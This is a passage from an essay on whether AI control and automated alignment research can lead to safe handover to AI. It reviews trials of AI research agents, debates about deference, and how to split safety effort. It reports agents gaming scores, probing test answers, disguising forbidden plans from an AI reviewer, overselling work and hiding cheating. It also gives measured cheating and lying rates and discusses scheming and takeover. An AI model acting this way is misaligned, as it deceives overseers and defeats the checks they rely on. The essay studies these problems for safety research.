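Only the last of these relies on control for the research itself. Carlsmith considers it very dangerous and thinks a company on course to do this should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If the company went ahead, it would need reliable checks on the research, ways to make the AI work to the best of its ability, and safeguards to keep the AI from escaping or manipulating people. He would want this to last only until the company had learned enough to rule out scheming in its later models.

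A company could not count on a scheming AI's good intentions, so it would have to judge the AI's research almost entirely by its content. Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about getting normal science from such an AI than about getting conceptual research. The company might use the AI to run experiments on how to detect scheming, because people could repeat them and check the results, but it would have little reason to believe the AI's argument that a superintelligence would be safe.

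## What trials of automated alignment research have found

In 2026, Anthropic published two trials of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human direction. The agents did very well in both trials, which used problems where a computer could score their answers. Evidence from work that is harder to check is less favorable and much less systematic.

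### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April trial was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the data used to train a strong one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI more capable than they are. If the strong model only learns to copy the weak model's labels, it will repeat the mistakes in them. Researchers want it to use what it already knows to do better than the weak model.

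Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured this by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is 60 percent, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no more accurate than the weak one, and a PGR of 1 means the weak model's labels work as well as correct ones.

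The models were small, with about 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, sharing their results on a forum and submitting their predictions to a server for scoring. They reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

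The conditions of the comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. But the plan to automate alignment research relies on AI labor being cheap and plentiful, so the extra hours are part of what the trial was meant to show.

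The agents in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) did best with a little guidance. Each one started with a vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal activity. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still nearly tripled the human score. Giving them a detailed workflow also made their results worse.

Some of the agents' methods also worked on other tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

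Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. According to the full write-up, the method had scored 0.78, so the trial did not cover the 0.97 method, although Anthropic's summary calls the one it tried the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues suspect they got too little information out of the base model because they tried only the simplest way of asking it to choose between two replies. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

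### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, since some models were right more often than others. Other agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the highest-scoring result. The most elaborate trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer.

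None of the researchers had predicted any of this. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. On mathematics and code, the tricks also worked on test questions that were deliberately different from the training questions. The researchers therefore based their main result on the chat task, which was harder to game, and they recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

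Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise those solutions themselves. This directly supports premise 5, that people can tell good results from bad ones, at least on a problem with a clear score. Wen and colleagues expect checking to get harder. They think that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify.

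### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on a wider range of problems (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each one, a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the behavior out of a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could not train the model to imitate a stronger one.

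The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was how much it closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one, as a share of that gap. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a zero on any benchmark makes the combined score zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, rather than the one-third an ordinary average would give. This kept agents from winning by doing well on only one benchmark. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

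Before each attempt, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. An AI monitor checked that the code did what the paper described.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which an AI tries to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Success therefore depended on people having several good measures of the same failure.

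The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not consider the contest between agents and humans a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. The evidence from the unseen benchmark and the Petri tests that the methods work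 is therefore stronger than the evidence from the contest that AI has better ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

In a final experiment, a slightly weaker model helped align a stronger one, as the plan to automate alignment would require. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri test of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score. Sonnet was also nearly as capable as the model it was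 working on, whereas people trying to align a superintelligence would be much less capable than the system they were aligning.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method.

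A low rate of cheating can still matter when people select the best result. At 2.4 percent, about four of 150 methods would involve cheating. If cheating raised scores above those of honest methods, people would select a cheating method whenever the monitor missed one of the four. Cheating rarely helped in this study, but the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that monitoring found. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about each flagged run, and it may have shared the agents' blind spots because it also powered them. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

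### Work without a score

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had a much worse experience with Opus 4.6, the model behind the April result, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5. He often gave them large, loosely defined jobs. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he writes that the models oversold their work, played down problems and often stopped early while claiming to have finished.

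For example, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published AI study and run some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. On another project, several agents had tried to improve a score, and he asked an AI to combine their approaches. The AI did not mention that one of the agents was blatantly cheating. It admitted this at once when he asked, but by then he had wasted time refining the combined version. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

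Using other AIs as reviewers helped, but the agents' write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers that failed work had succeeded. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. When agents cheated, they got less done but their work looked better, so a good review could be a poor sign of progress. His impression is that AI's ability to make its work look good is improving faster than its ability to do good work.

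Greenblatt suspects that the models' training rewarded them for appearing to succeed, and does not think they were deliberately sabotaging his work. He estimated a 70 percent chance, roughly, that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree about the answer.

Greenblatt's account is one expert's experience. He did not sample tasks or record failures under fixed rules, and he says his way of using AI makes these problems more common and more visible, so his account cannot show how often AI research is misleading. But unlike the Anthropic trials, it covers long, open-ended projects of the kind that alignment research involves.

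### Measured rates of cheating

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from counts made under fixed conditions. Both come from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their models, and concern coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing such a task in 29 percent of samples, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behavior.

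Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, but only 12.5 percent of the time when the instructions told it not to, according to a table from its system card reproduced in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Opus 4.6's rate fell only from 45 to 37.5 percent, so the newer model was better at following the instruction.

These rates measure how often a model cheats on tasks it cannot complete. Most coding tasks can be completed, so the rates would be a poor estimate of cheating in everyday work. They may be more relevant to alignment, because some alignment problems may be too hard for the AI asked to solve them. In those cases, the most useful response would be for the AI to admit that it had failed.

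Rates also vary greatly between tests. The British AI Security Institute gave each model 475 runs on cybersecurity tasks and counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The table compares these results with those from the impossible coding tasks. The Claude figure in the middle column comes from a different test than the two GPT figures.

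| Model | Cheated or lied on impossible coding tasks | Cheated on cybersecurity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 9.1% |

The model that did best on one kind of task did worst on the other. A company therefore could not assume that a low rate on coding, or on the ten alignment failures in the August trial, would hold in other research.

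Models also cheat at very different rates on the same test. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 percent.

Models have become more honest about unfinished work. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model summarizes a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8. This fits Greenblatt's forecast for work that is easy to check. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives five examples in which the model fell short of human researchers. Two involved fabrication, and in two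 the model skipped an easy check.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Greenblatt's models usually admitted it when asked, but the AI Security Institute found that models did not do so consistently. The models in the Institute's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

People also see only a small part of what agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), staff usually review an agent's activity only after other AI agents have filtered it. Anthropic reports that its staff manually review about 50 runs a week. At that pace, reading all 1,601 runs from the August study would take about 32 weeks. So telling good research from bad already depends partly on AI reviewers, which Greenblatt found easy to mislead.

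### The contrast with mathematics

Despite these weaknesses, AI can settle very hard questions when a machine can check the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than polynomially with the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) calls this the most important result in computational complexity so far this year. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

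A mathematician does not need to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because Lean rejects false steps even if the AI oversells its work. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

Very little of alignment has this form. Researchers can prove theorems about an idealized AI, but somebody has to judge whether a real model matches the ideal. Researchers have not agreed on how to express "this model will not betray us" mathematically.

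More of alignment research resembles the Anthropic trials, in which people define a score that tracks what they care about. Such scores allow fast progress, but agents can game them, as they did in April. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because public benchmarks existed for them. They point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and some may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test for those slower failures would take much longer, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities.

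The rest is judgment that is hard to supervise, such as whether a result on a small model will hold for a large one. Nobody has measured how alignment research divides among proofs, scores and judgment, but even a small share of judgment can determine how reliable the whole is. For example, a safety assessment might rely on ten independent steps. Nine are each 99 percent likely to be right because people can check them, and the last is a judgment that is 60 percent likely to be right. The chance that all ten are right is about 55 percent, and making the nine checkable steps perfect would raise it only to 60 percent.

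Anthropic hopes that research on problems with scores will eventually help with problems that lack them. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train AI to evaluate research that people find hard to judge. That possibility was a good reason to study weak-to-strong methods in the April trial. But the best method did less well on code, and another failed on a production model, so the agents do not seem to have found such a general method yet.

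### What the trials tested

The trials support premise 5 for research where people can define success in advance and keep a test out of the agents' reach. In those conditions, researchers could let agents try hundreds of ideas and pick out ones that worked. This has practical value because developers want to reduce deception and sycophancy in the models they sell.

But in both trials, benchmarks decided which methods were best, so the outcome did not depend on people recognizing a wrong conclusion that had no score attached. The production test shows why this matters, because a method that had scored 0.78 made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found this out safely by trying the method on the real model and measuring the result, but the same kind of surprise with a superintelligence could be fatal.

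### An experiment on the reviewers

A more direct test of premise 5 would measure how well people review AI research. One proposal is to give AI safety researchers a mix of sound and faulty work, without telling them which is which, and see whether they catch the faults.

The hard part is finding research with a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Agents could receive a project's early notes and code, finish the work and write a report, and the organizers could compare the agents' conclusions with what the original researchers found. The mistakes in these reports would be ones that AI makes naturally. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest telling an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and having a second team, with AI help, look for them.

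A full experiment could combine both sources. Some reports would contain a bug in the code, others a test that does not measure what it should, and others a conclusion that goes beyond the data. The organizers would also include faulty reports by humans, to see whether AI's mistakes are harder to catch. They would randomly assign reviewers to work alone or with AI help, and for either a day or a week.

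The main result would be the share of faulty reports that reviewers accept, measured separately for each kind of fault. If they accepted 5 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between 2 and 11 percent, and if they accepted 50, between 40 and 60 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish good reviewers from those who do little better than chance. It would not be enough for a decision that could be catastrophic if wrong, because showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 faulty reports, all of them rejected. Having several people review each report would also show whether they miss the same faults.

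Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 200 eight-hour reviews would cost $240,000, a modest amount for an AI company, though finding enough qualified reviewers might be harder.

A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If experienced researchers missed fairly simple faults, a company would have little reason to expect them to catch subtle ones and could stop relying on their approval for that kind of research. If they caught nearly all the faults, the company could rely on them more for similar work, but the result would apply only to faults that somebody already knew how to recognize.

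## Whether control only postpones the hard problem

Premise 6 is that the AI's research will be good enough for developers to move beyond relying on control. Critics doubt this because a company that has used one AI safely still has to align the next, more capable one. In their view, control delays the hard problem without making it easier.

### When putting a problem off is progress

Deferring a problem leaves the same problem for later or for somebody else. That differs from solving part of it. A mathematician who has proved half the steps of a theorem has not proved the theorem, but has less left to do. Deferring a problem also differs from handing it to somebody better equipped, as when a family doctor refers a patient to a heart surgeon. The patient is not yet healthier but is more likely to be cured, provided the doctor can tell a good surgeon from a bad one.

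Control on its own only postpones the problem, since monitoring an AI does nothing to align its successor. But defenders of control combine it with other strategies. Carlsmith proposes splitting the problem by automating the research that people can check and using it to find ways of checking the rest. A company could also hand the problem over by letting a trustworthy AI work out how to align a superintelligence.

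Control can be progress even if it only postpones the hard problem. Postponing makes sense if people will be able to recognize a solution, and if the problem will be easier later or they will have more resources for solving it. Extra resources can partly make up for a problem that gets no easier, but postponing does harm if the problem gets harder faster than resources grow. Even with an easier problem and more resources, people who can't recognize a solution may stop work before they have found one.

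Alignment should become easier to study during the window. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, and those methods may not work on stronger ones. They could then experiment on dangerous AI during the window. But if developers keep building models, the next one also becomes harder to align.

Alignment research will almost certainly have more resources, because AI labor will be plentiful. This helps only if alignment benefits more than capability research does, or if developers hold back on capabilities. The biggest difficulty is recognizing success, since people are worst at judging research that no proof or experiment can settle.

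### A chain of generations

Wentworth's story of how control fails has two stages, early AI and superintelligence, but in *The Case Against AI Control Research* he also considers a version with more. In that version, the last AI before superintelligence has to work out how to align it. The AI before that has to make its successor safe and also get it to solve the problem. The same goes for every earlier generation, back to the first transformatively useful AI and the people who build it. Those people would have to start a chain in which every generation does this, which is much harder than keeping the first AI from killing anybody.

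Bowkis and colleagues describe much the same chain as a plan. Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1 and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each increase in capability is small enough for the current agent to handle. The assessment also has to establish that the company will be able to judge Agent N+1's alignment research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

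Their plan requires that the first agent in the chain not be scheming. Control could relax this requirement for a while by letting a company get work from an agent it does not trust. But safeguards fail once an AI is capable enough, so before then the company needs an agent it has good reason to trust.

A long chain needs very reliable steps. Suppose five generations each hand the work to the next, and each of these handovers has a 95 percent chance of going well. All five then go well only 77 percent of the time. If each has a 99 percent chance, the figure is about 95 percent. In general, the chance that n handovers all succeed is

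P = qⁿ

where q is the chance that any one of them succeeds.

The formula assumes that success in one handover does not affect the chance of success in the next. In practice it probably would. If each generation were better than the last at finding flaws in itself and its successor, the risk would fall along the chain. Errors can also accumulate, for example if later agents rely on a flawed test that an earlier one invented. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

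| Assumption about the five handovers | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5% risk of failure, independently | 77% |
| Each has a 1% risk of failure, independently | 95% |
| The risk starts at 5% and halves each time | 91% |
| The risk starts at 5% and doubles each time | 8% |
| All depend on one assumption that is 95% likely to be right, and nothing else can go wrong | 95% |

If the risk keeps halving, even an endless chain succeeds about 90 percent of the time, but if it keeps doubling, even a short chain is likely to fail. So the number of generations matters less than whether each generation of AI is more or less trustworthy than the last. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because if the shared assumption is wrong, all five handovers fail together and no generation can notice.

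### Exits short of superintelligence

Defenders answer that control only has to last until developers meet an exit condition, not all the way to superintelligence. An exit condition is whatever developers must achieve to continue safely without control.

In an online discussion, Ryan Greenblatt proposed aiming for AI that is capable and wise enough to replace almost all humans, including top researchers. It would also have to be aligned enough for people to trust it on questions they cannot check, such as what to do next given what people want. It would not need to be wildly superhuman, and Greenblatt would not want to leave the long-term future entirely to its judgment.

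Developers could then ask this AI for a strategy, have it study how to align much smarter models, or use it to control models somewhat smarter than itself. The AI that people end up trusting need not be the one they controlled. A company could use untrusted AI to run experiments on scheming, learn from the results how to train a better system, and hand over only to that one.

Greenblatt would first rule out scheming, because scheming would make tests misleading. Developers would then build tests of wisdom and improve the AI until it did well on them, while trying not to train it merely to pass.

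He admits that this research is hard and that he and his colleagues do not have many great ideas for it. That difficulty is his main worry. He is less worried about whether developers can get AI to help, and thinks that even a scheming AI could contribute a good deal. This matters because control mostly deals with getting AI to help, not with the difficulty of the research.

His alternative exit is for governments and companies to coordinate well enough to avoid building uncontrollable AI for a long time, such as more than ten years, and then figure something else out. This only defers the problem, but it could still be progress if people used the time well. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China make a verified deal under which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment. That would give human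 researchers time to find and correct their mistakes, which a few months would not.

Greenblatt also helped write a roadmap for a responsible AI company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, it includes two other ways out. The first is to emulate human brains on computers, so that human minds can work at the speed of AI and nobody has to trust an AI's judgment. The roadmap's very low-confidence estimate is that this would take 3 to 5 years of massive effort with the help of powerful AI, which makes it almost hopeless for a company with such a short lead. The second is for the company to stop, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research that it can give to whoever gets ahead, but few chief executives would agree to that.

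### The basin of good deference

Greenblatt explains handover at length in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). Under what he calls full deference, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage risks from outside the company, and make the strategic decisions. If they were egregiously misaligned, people could no longer control them.

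*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, because people can do one without the other. Full deference involves both, but a company might hand over decisions and little trust by letting an AI choose which experiments to run while keeping safeguards that could stop it from doing serious harm.

Greenblatt recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than it needs to be, probably around the level of top human experts. He expects weaker AI to be less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He thinks it would still be fast enough, since it might run more than 30 times as fast as a person.

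The AI would not have to be perfectly aligned. Greenblatt hopes that it would make its successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than itself, and that they would do the same for theirs. He describes an AI good enough to start this process as being in a "basin of good deference", where the risk of failure falls with each handover.

He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easy it is to enter. He takes more seriously the possibility that it exists but is very hard to reach.

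To stay in the basin as capabilities grow, the AI has to keep improving its successors' alignment and judgment. Greenblatt calls the effort this takes, relative to the effort spent on capabilities, a tax. The tax could be negligible if researchers found methods that kept working as AI improved, or it could mean spending ten times as much effort on alignment and judgment as on capabilities.

The size of the tax determines how much of a lead the company needs. Suppose it needs two months of capability work to reach a point where rivals can no longer cause a catastrophe. A 50 percent tax extends this to three months, so the company needs a one-month lead to stay ahead of an equally fast rival that has no tax. If the tax is ten times the capability work, it needs a 20-month lead.

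The AI could extend the lead by negotiating with rivals, helping to change government policy or sharing its alignment methods. Greenblatt also expects the tax to fall over time. He thinks this work benefits more from extra labor than capability research does, and that AI will make labor cheap relative to computing power.

He thinks that, given a good start, the AI has an over 90 percent chance of successfully managing these risks, even with a lead of only about a month, though he puts a question mark after the percentage.

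### How much rests on a good start

The 90 percent figure depends heavily on its condition. For most of the discussion, Greenblatt assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, although he considers scheming a large part of the difficulty. A good start also requires an AI that does careful work on questions nobody can check.

If a bad start always leads to failure, the overall chance of success is the chance of a good start multiplied by 0.9. A company with a 90 percent chance of a good start would succeed 81 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance would succeed 18 percent of the time. The 0.9 estimate is therefore encouraging about what happens after a successful handover, but it gives little indication of whether developers can achieve one.

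The roadmap is much more pessimistic about the whole process. The company in it would pause when its AI became capable enough for handover, use most of its lead for safety work, and leave the rest for the AI to use after handover. Yet the roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". This is compatible with Greenblatt's 90 percent. If the plan had a 50 percent chance of success overall, and a good start led to success 90 percent of the time, the chance of a good start would be about 56 percent.

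Greenblatt and his co-author expect real companies to do worse. They think companies will probably build past the level at which they should have paused and never deliberately decide to hand over to AI. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suggests that companies would avoid the decision because handing over sounds scarier than building ever more powerful AI. People would instead become too slow to follow what the AI was doing, so a handover could happen without anybody concluding that the AI was trustworthy.

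A careful company could run a trial before handover. At 50 times human speed, an AI would do about 12 human years of work in the three months after handover. A trial a fifth as long would take 18 days and cover about two and a half years of work. Greenblatt therefore thinks the main problem is judging the work, rather than its length, because people might need months or years to evaluate a project of that size if it involved a lot of conceptual reasoning. He thinks such tests could guide improvements to the AI but would not provide high assurance, and that they would probably be a huge mess if a company had only a few months.

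He also wants the AI to keep assessing how the handover is going and to bring people back in if that would be better. But human expertise may shrink as AI labor grows, and people may lose the ability to take the work back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* warns that this decline could go unnoticed, because reviewers can still sound competent long after they can no longer produce equivalent work. A successful handover may make this worse, since nothing goes wrong to reveal the loss and paying people to stay in practice looks like a waste.

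### "Automation collapse"

The essay *Automation collapse* (October 2024) examines whether AI can spare people the work of showing that an alignment method is safe. It considers three ways to divide the labor:

1. People design the overall method and AI fills in details, for example by describing what each part of a neural network does.
2. AI designs the method, and people judge it by how well the resulting models do in tests.
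3. AI designs the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the test results.

According to the essay, judging by results is not really a separate option. It seems the most attractive one because AI does the hard thinking and people only have to look at how the models behave. But suppose an AI invents a training method, and a model trained with it passes every test. To be confident that the model is safe, people still need a reason to think that an unsafe model would have failed.

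People could justify trusting the AI's work by understanding what it did and why it should work, but then they are checking its reasoning. Or they could show that their whole setup, including the AI researcher, its working environment and the tests, would catch any unsafe model. But then they have designed a safety method themselves and have to justify it, just as if AI had only filled in the details, and this is the collapse that the paper's title refers to.

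Automation can still be useful despite the collapse, since AI could make the research much faster, as it did in Anthropic's April trial. But in that trial, people chose the problem and how to score it, and they still had to decide what a high score on two small models implied about superintelligence.

The essay also recommends that people who can justify a heavily automated method check whether a less automated one would be enough. The less automated method might work with weaker AI, which would be available sooner, less likely to be misaligned, and easier to contain.

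*Automation collapse* leaves out full deference, in which people trust the AI to know when it is right, because this takes more capable AI than automated alignment research would normally start with. The paper therefore does not show that Greenblatt's exit condition is impossible, but its argument does apply to the work needed to reach that condition. Greenblatt would improve AI by testing its behavior, and somebody would have to explain why an AI that passed the tests could be trusted with tasks they did not cover. If the AI wrote this explanation, people would have to check it before they had good reason to trust the AI.

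### Well-meaning AI that is not good enough

One commenter in an online discussion of handover argued that an AI that means well but cannot solve hard alignment problems could be more dangerous than one that does not try very hard. Lack of effort shows up on easy tasks too, so users notice it and companies have a commercial reason to fix it. Once they fix it, the AI may seem well aligned but still get the hardest problems wrong, with solutions that look right to people and to itself.

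Greenblatt's partial answer is that the AI would need only about as much judgment as thoughtful human safety researchers have, even though these researchers disagree strongly. Poor judgment on difficult questions might make its progress five times slower, but it would supply far more labor than people do. Developers could also combine several ways of reasoning to avoid relying on just one.

This is a good answer if poor judgment only slows the work. It is less convincing if poor judgment leads the AI to accept a wrong solution, because a company has a reason to stop only if it knows it has no solution. An AI that can tell when it has failed may therefore be safer to hand over to than a smarter but overconfident one.

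However, the AI might go ahead despite its doubts, and an honest warning helps only if there is enough time to act on it. Greenblatt says an outside threat could sometimes make building more capable AI less risky than waiting, even if nobody could be confident that the new AI was aligned.

Developers also cannot count on AI gaining good judgment as it becomes more capable. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions on tasks that customers can check, but weaker ones to make it good at philosophy or long-term strategy. In a discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of its writers agreed that making AI philosophically competent enough for handover "may be very difficult and not happen by default."

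### What survives the window

Some critics object that meeting the exit condition already requires solving the hard problem. To hand over safely, people need an AI whose more powerful successors will stay aligned, and these critics consider creating such an AI the core of aligning a superintelligence.

The objection that control only postpones the hard problem is partly right, but people may not need to know how to align a superintelligence before they hand alignment research to an AI they trust. Nobody would insist on knowing that before handing the work to a large group of capable, well-meaning human researchers with decades to spend on it. Critics can answer that people understand human motives far better than an AI's, so handing over to AI may be more like handing over to aliens. How much easier a safe handover is than aligning a superintelligence therefore depends on how well people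 can understand the first AI they trust.

If the basin of good deference exists, people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They can hand that work to AI that is better equipped to do it, but they still have to establish that this AI will not scheme, will work carefully where nobody can check it, and will detect its own failures. Controlled AI can help establish this by running experiments and looking for mistakes, but people cannot simply take the word of an AI they do not yet trust.

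Control can't postpone this part of the hard problem beyond the window. Solving it is probably easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because the AI would be closer to human ability and people could study it while they could still control it. But nobody has yet shown how to do it, and current tests are weakest on the kind of work that people would be handing over. If developers reach the end of the window without solving it, the work they did under control may still be useful, but their only safe option will be to hold off on building more capable AI.

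## How much effort control should get beside alignment research

If control postpones part of the hard problem, someone still has to work on that part. Safety researchers are scarce, and those who work on control methods such as monitoring have less time for alignment. The best division of effort depends largely on whether most of the danger comes from the first transformatively useful AI or later, from superintelligence.

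### What researchers have recommended

In 2024 Redwood Research recommended investing at least about as much in control as in alignment. Xu, himself an alignment researcher, reached a similar view that year in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*. He reasoned that people should switch fields until one more researcher would reduce the risk equally in either, and guessed that this would happen when researchers were split about 50/50. He compared a company that relies only on alignment to a hedge fund that hires loyal people but lets them take its trading strategies home on a USB stick.

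Wentworth would give control much less. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he accepts that early AI might have a 2 to 20 percent chance of scheming successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes later, mainly because of slop. Shlegeris replied that the argument did not persuade him to give control less than about 20 percent of safety research. He did not justify a figure in detail, partly because doing so would require complicated forecasts. An escaped AI might, for example, push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided.

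In an online discussion in 2026, Greenblatt guessed that perhaps a third of the risk comes from AI that schemes before it can replace human researchers, and the other two thirds from more capable AI, at a stage when people should ideally have handed the research over to AI already. He would still put about 60 percent of the effort into early schemers and 40 percent into the handover, because he thinks it is much harder to improve the handover without also advancing capabilities. The 60 percent covers research on preventing scheming as well as control. Greenblatt thought people were investing too little both in control and in making AI good at conceptual work that is hard to check. Another participant replied that researchers could try many things to improve the handover but had relatively few options for dealing with scheming.

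*I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, by Alec Harris (2026), estimates that of about 750 technical safety researchers at established organizations, roughly 40 work on control and 180 on alignment. Harris would like about eight alignment researchers for every control researcher. He guesses that control would do about a quarter as much good as alignment with the same number of people, and that control researchers will run out of good ideas about twice as fast.

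Harris mainly argues that control becomes useful against takeover only once an AI is capable enough to take over. From then on, each improvement in the safeguards has to hold back a more capable AI. Alignment researchers work with data and training algorithms, and he expects that work to get harder more slowly. One commenter answered that control also matters earlier, because an AI too weak to take over could still sabotage alignment research or set up a rogue deployment. Another preferred a ratio of three or four to one, close to the present one, noting that AI companies already have commercial reasons to work on near-term alignment.

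By Harris's count, Shlegeris's 20 percent would mean 150 people working on control instead of 40. Harris would rather expand alignment to about 320 people by drawing them from other fields, such as interpretability, but he doesn't want to shrink control.

These ratios are also less exact than they look, because much research helps with both control and alignment. A commenter on Xu's post made this objection, and a Redwood researcher agreed. The distinction works better for a company's reasons for thinking its AI is safe to use. The company may think the AI couldn't do serious harm without getting caught, or that it wouldn't try. A tool for detecting deception could support either reason.

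### A two-phase model

One commenter on Wentworth's essay put numbers on his two stages. People have to survive both early AI and superintelligence, so their overall chance is

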